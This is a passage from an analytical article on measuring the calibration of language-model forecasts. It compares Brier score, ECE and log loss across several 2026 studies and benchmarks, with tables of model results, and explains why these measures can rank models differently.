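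The Brier score and ECE put 92 of the 105 pairs of models in the same order. The table below gives some of the results. The last column is the Brier score each participant would have had if it had stated its overall accuracy as its confidence every time, which is a(1 − a) for accuracy a.

| Participant | Accuracy | Brier score | ECE | Brier score with constant confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 76.0% | 0.103 | 0.069 | 0.182 |
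| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 82.7% | 0.103 | 0.086 | 0.143 |
| Human volunteer | 70.5% | 0.105 | 0.053 | 0.208 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.5% | 0.149 | 0.141 | 0.190 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 70.8% | 0.183 | 0.110 | 0.207 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 55.3% | 0.367 | 0.344 | 0.247 |

The human volunteer has the lowest ECE but only the third-best Brier score. With 200 questions, that difference in ECE means little. If a calibrated model gave 100 answers with 95% confidence, 50 with 75% and 50 with 25%, its ECE would still average about 0.03. The reversal between Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 is larger, and both measures varied little between runs. But all three runs used the same questions, so the reversal might not hold on a new set. The results also can't show which model is better calibrated, since their true calibration errors are unknown.

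Each model here predicts whether its own answer is right, so the events differ between models even though the questions are the same. The uncertainty term in Murphy's decomposition therefore doesn't cancel when their Brier scores are compared, as it would if two forecasters were predicting the same rain. Gemini 3.1 Pro could have had a Brier score of 0.143 by saying 82.7% every time, whereas Opus 4.6 would have had 0.182. Both reached 0.103, so Opus 4.6 gained about twice as much from varying its confidence, but their scores were equal because Gemini gave more correct answers.

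ffrench-Constant and colleagues treat the Brier score itself as the measure of calibration, and call Opus 4.6 the best calibrated on that basis. They also compare the models with a baseline of 0.1875, the score for guessing among four options and stating 25%. A score above this baseline doesn't prove poor calibration. A model that is right half the time and always states 50% is perfectly calibrated and scores 0.25. No calibrated model can have an expected score above 0.25, however, so the 0.367 of Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite is strong evidence of miscalibration even without the ECE.

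*Teaching Language Models to Forecast Research Success Through Comparative Idea Evaluation* (2026) similarly credits a fine-tuned Qwen3 model with the best "overall calibration" based on its Brier score of 0.1676, although its ECE of 0.1463 was second best.

In *XDecideBench* (2026), a multilingual benchmark, ten models ranked almost the same by accuracy as by Brier skill, a version of the Brier score that measures improvement over a reference forecast. The rank correlation was 0.96, which for ten models without ties means that only one of the 45 pairs changed order. This wording is therefore risky, because readers could mistake what is mostly an accuracy ranking for a calibration ranking.

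ECE can also depend less on the choice of bins than usual. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model forecast its own success on open conjectures, and its forecasts were too high in every bin. The ECE therefore equalled the gap between the average forecast and the overall success rate, about 0.51. Merging bins would not have changed it, because the bins' errors were all in the same direction and couldn't cancel.

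### Forecasts of real events

People who forecast elections, prices or wars have long used proper scores, and most evaluations of language models on such questions do too. Forecasters who answer the same questions are predicting the same events, so the uncertainty term again cancels when their scores are compared.

Turtel, Wilczewski and colleagues (2026), in *How Proper Scoring Rules Shape LLM Forecasting*, trained five versions of the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B by reinforcement learning on 7,076 questions from news events. The only planned difference was the proper score that served as the reward. They then tested all five, and the untrained model, on 965 other questions:

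| Reward in training | Log loss | Brier score | ECE | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log score | 0.513 | 0.1653 | 0.043 | 0.741 |
| Brier score | 0.519 | 0.1648 | 0.057 | 0.751 |
| Beta(2,8) score | 0.522 | 0.1677 | 0.045 | 0.737 |
| Spherical score | 0.527 | 0.1680 | 0.054 | 0.735 |
| Beta(8,8) score | 0.554 | 0.1731 | 0.095 | 0.737 |
| None | 0.559 | 0.1861 | 0.110 | 0.725 |

The two beta scores and the spherical score are proper scores. The first beta score puts most weight on low probabilities, and the second on probabilities near 0.5.

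Log loss and ECE rank 13 of the 15 pairs of models in the same order. Both exceptions involve the Brier-trained model, which comes second by log loss but fourth by ECE. It has the highest AUC, so better separation of the questions probably made up for somewhat worse calibration in its log loss.

The differences are small, though. With 965 questions in ten bins, a calibrated model could have an ECE of up to about 0.03 by chance. Turtel and colleagues collected five forecasts per question, but these share one outcome, so they don't provide five times as many independent cases. They also trained most versions only once. When they repeated the training with the log and Brier rewards, the small differences in overall performance changed from run to run.

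The disagreement is much larger in the results of Dai and colleagues, who used questions from the forecasting platforms Metaculus and Polymarket. The human crowd had a Brier score of 0.061, an ECE of 0.055 and an AUC of 0.958. Claude Sonnet 4's forecasts, after a small trained model had adjusted them, had a Brier score of 0.125, an ECE of 0.027 and an AUC of 0.742. The adjusted forecasts had about half the crowd's ECE, but the crowd was far better at telling which events would happen. The crowd may have had later information, since the Polymarket forecasts came from prices up to the close of each market.

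The same results can be used to compare versions of one model's forecasts. Dai and colleagues score the original, Platt-scaled and isotonic versions of six models' forecasts, and do the same for two of those models on a second set of questions, which gives 24 such comparisons. The Brier score and ECE rank the two versions the same way in 20 of them, and in the other four the rounded Brier scores are tied. These are sample values, and isotonic regression merges some forecasts, but the pattern is what we would expect from the distinction in *Metrics Reloaded*.

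### Scores from different question sets

A forecaster's log loss also depends on how predictable the questions are. A perfectly calibrated forecaster has an expected log loss of 0.693 on questions with even odds, but 0.325 on questions where one outcome has a probability of 90%. The miscalibrated forecaster B has a log loss of 0.470 on the more predictable questions, which is still lower than a calibrated forecaster's on even-odds questions. The Brier score has the same problem: a calibrated forecaster's expected score is 0.25 on the even-odds questions and 0.09 on the more predictable ones.

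Replacing a tenth of the even-odds questions in a test set with questions that have a 90% chance of resolving to yes lowers a calibrated forecaster's log loss by 0.037. That is nearly as much as the 0.045 reduction from the best of the five rewards in the experiment by Turtel and colleagues. In their test set, 28.5% of the questions resolved to yes, so always forecasting 28.5% would have given a log loss of 0.598. This is a more useful baseline for the trained model's 0.513 than 0.693, the log loss of always forecasting 50%.

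Qwen3-32B's stated forecasts had a Brier score of 0.158 on the Metaculus and Polymarket questions that Dai and colleagues used, but 0.238 on their second set, from the prediction market Kalshi. Its ECE was slightly better on Kalshi, at 0.097 compared with 0.111 on the first set, and its AUC hardly changed. A likely reason for the worse Brier score is that outcomes in the first set were more one-sided and therefore easier to predict.

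Recalibration did not carry over between the sets either. Platt scaling lowered the model's ECE from 0.111 to 0.079 on the first set but raised it from 0.097 to 0.148 on Kalshi, where the Brier score also rose. Calibration depends on both the model and the population of questions, which is why Maier-Hein and colleagues restrict comparisons between classifiers to one dataset and ask researchers to recheck calibration on each new group of patients.

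ForecastBench, a benchmark that keeps adding new questions about future events, can't always compare forecasters on the same questions. According to Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)*, its superforecasters (people with an exceptional forecasting record) answered a fixed set of questions in mid-2024, while AI systems now answer entirely different ones. Good Judgment is a forecasting company with an interest in how its own forecasters rank, but the point is correct. ForecastBench adjusts Brier scores for question difficulty and converts them to a scale on which, according to Epoch AI, 100% is perfect and 50% is an uninformed guess. The comparison therefore depends on how accurately difficulty is estimated, and even a perfect adjustment would not separate calibration from refinement.

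Peng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Two Heads Are Better Than One*, avoid the adjustment by comparing forecasters only on questions that all of them answered. From ForecastBench data on 70 language-model forecasters, they formed 16 groups, each with more than 1,000 shared subquestions (the separate yes-or-no parts of a question). They measure accuracy with the Brier score and calibration with ECE, and note that a lower ECE need not mean a lower Brier score. Some questions have several subquestions, such as whether it will rain in both of two cities or only in the first. Their Brier score counts each question once, however many subquestions it has, but their ECE counts every subquestion separately, which could also make the two measures disagree.
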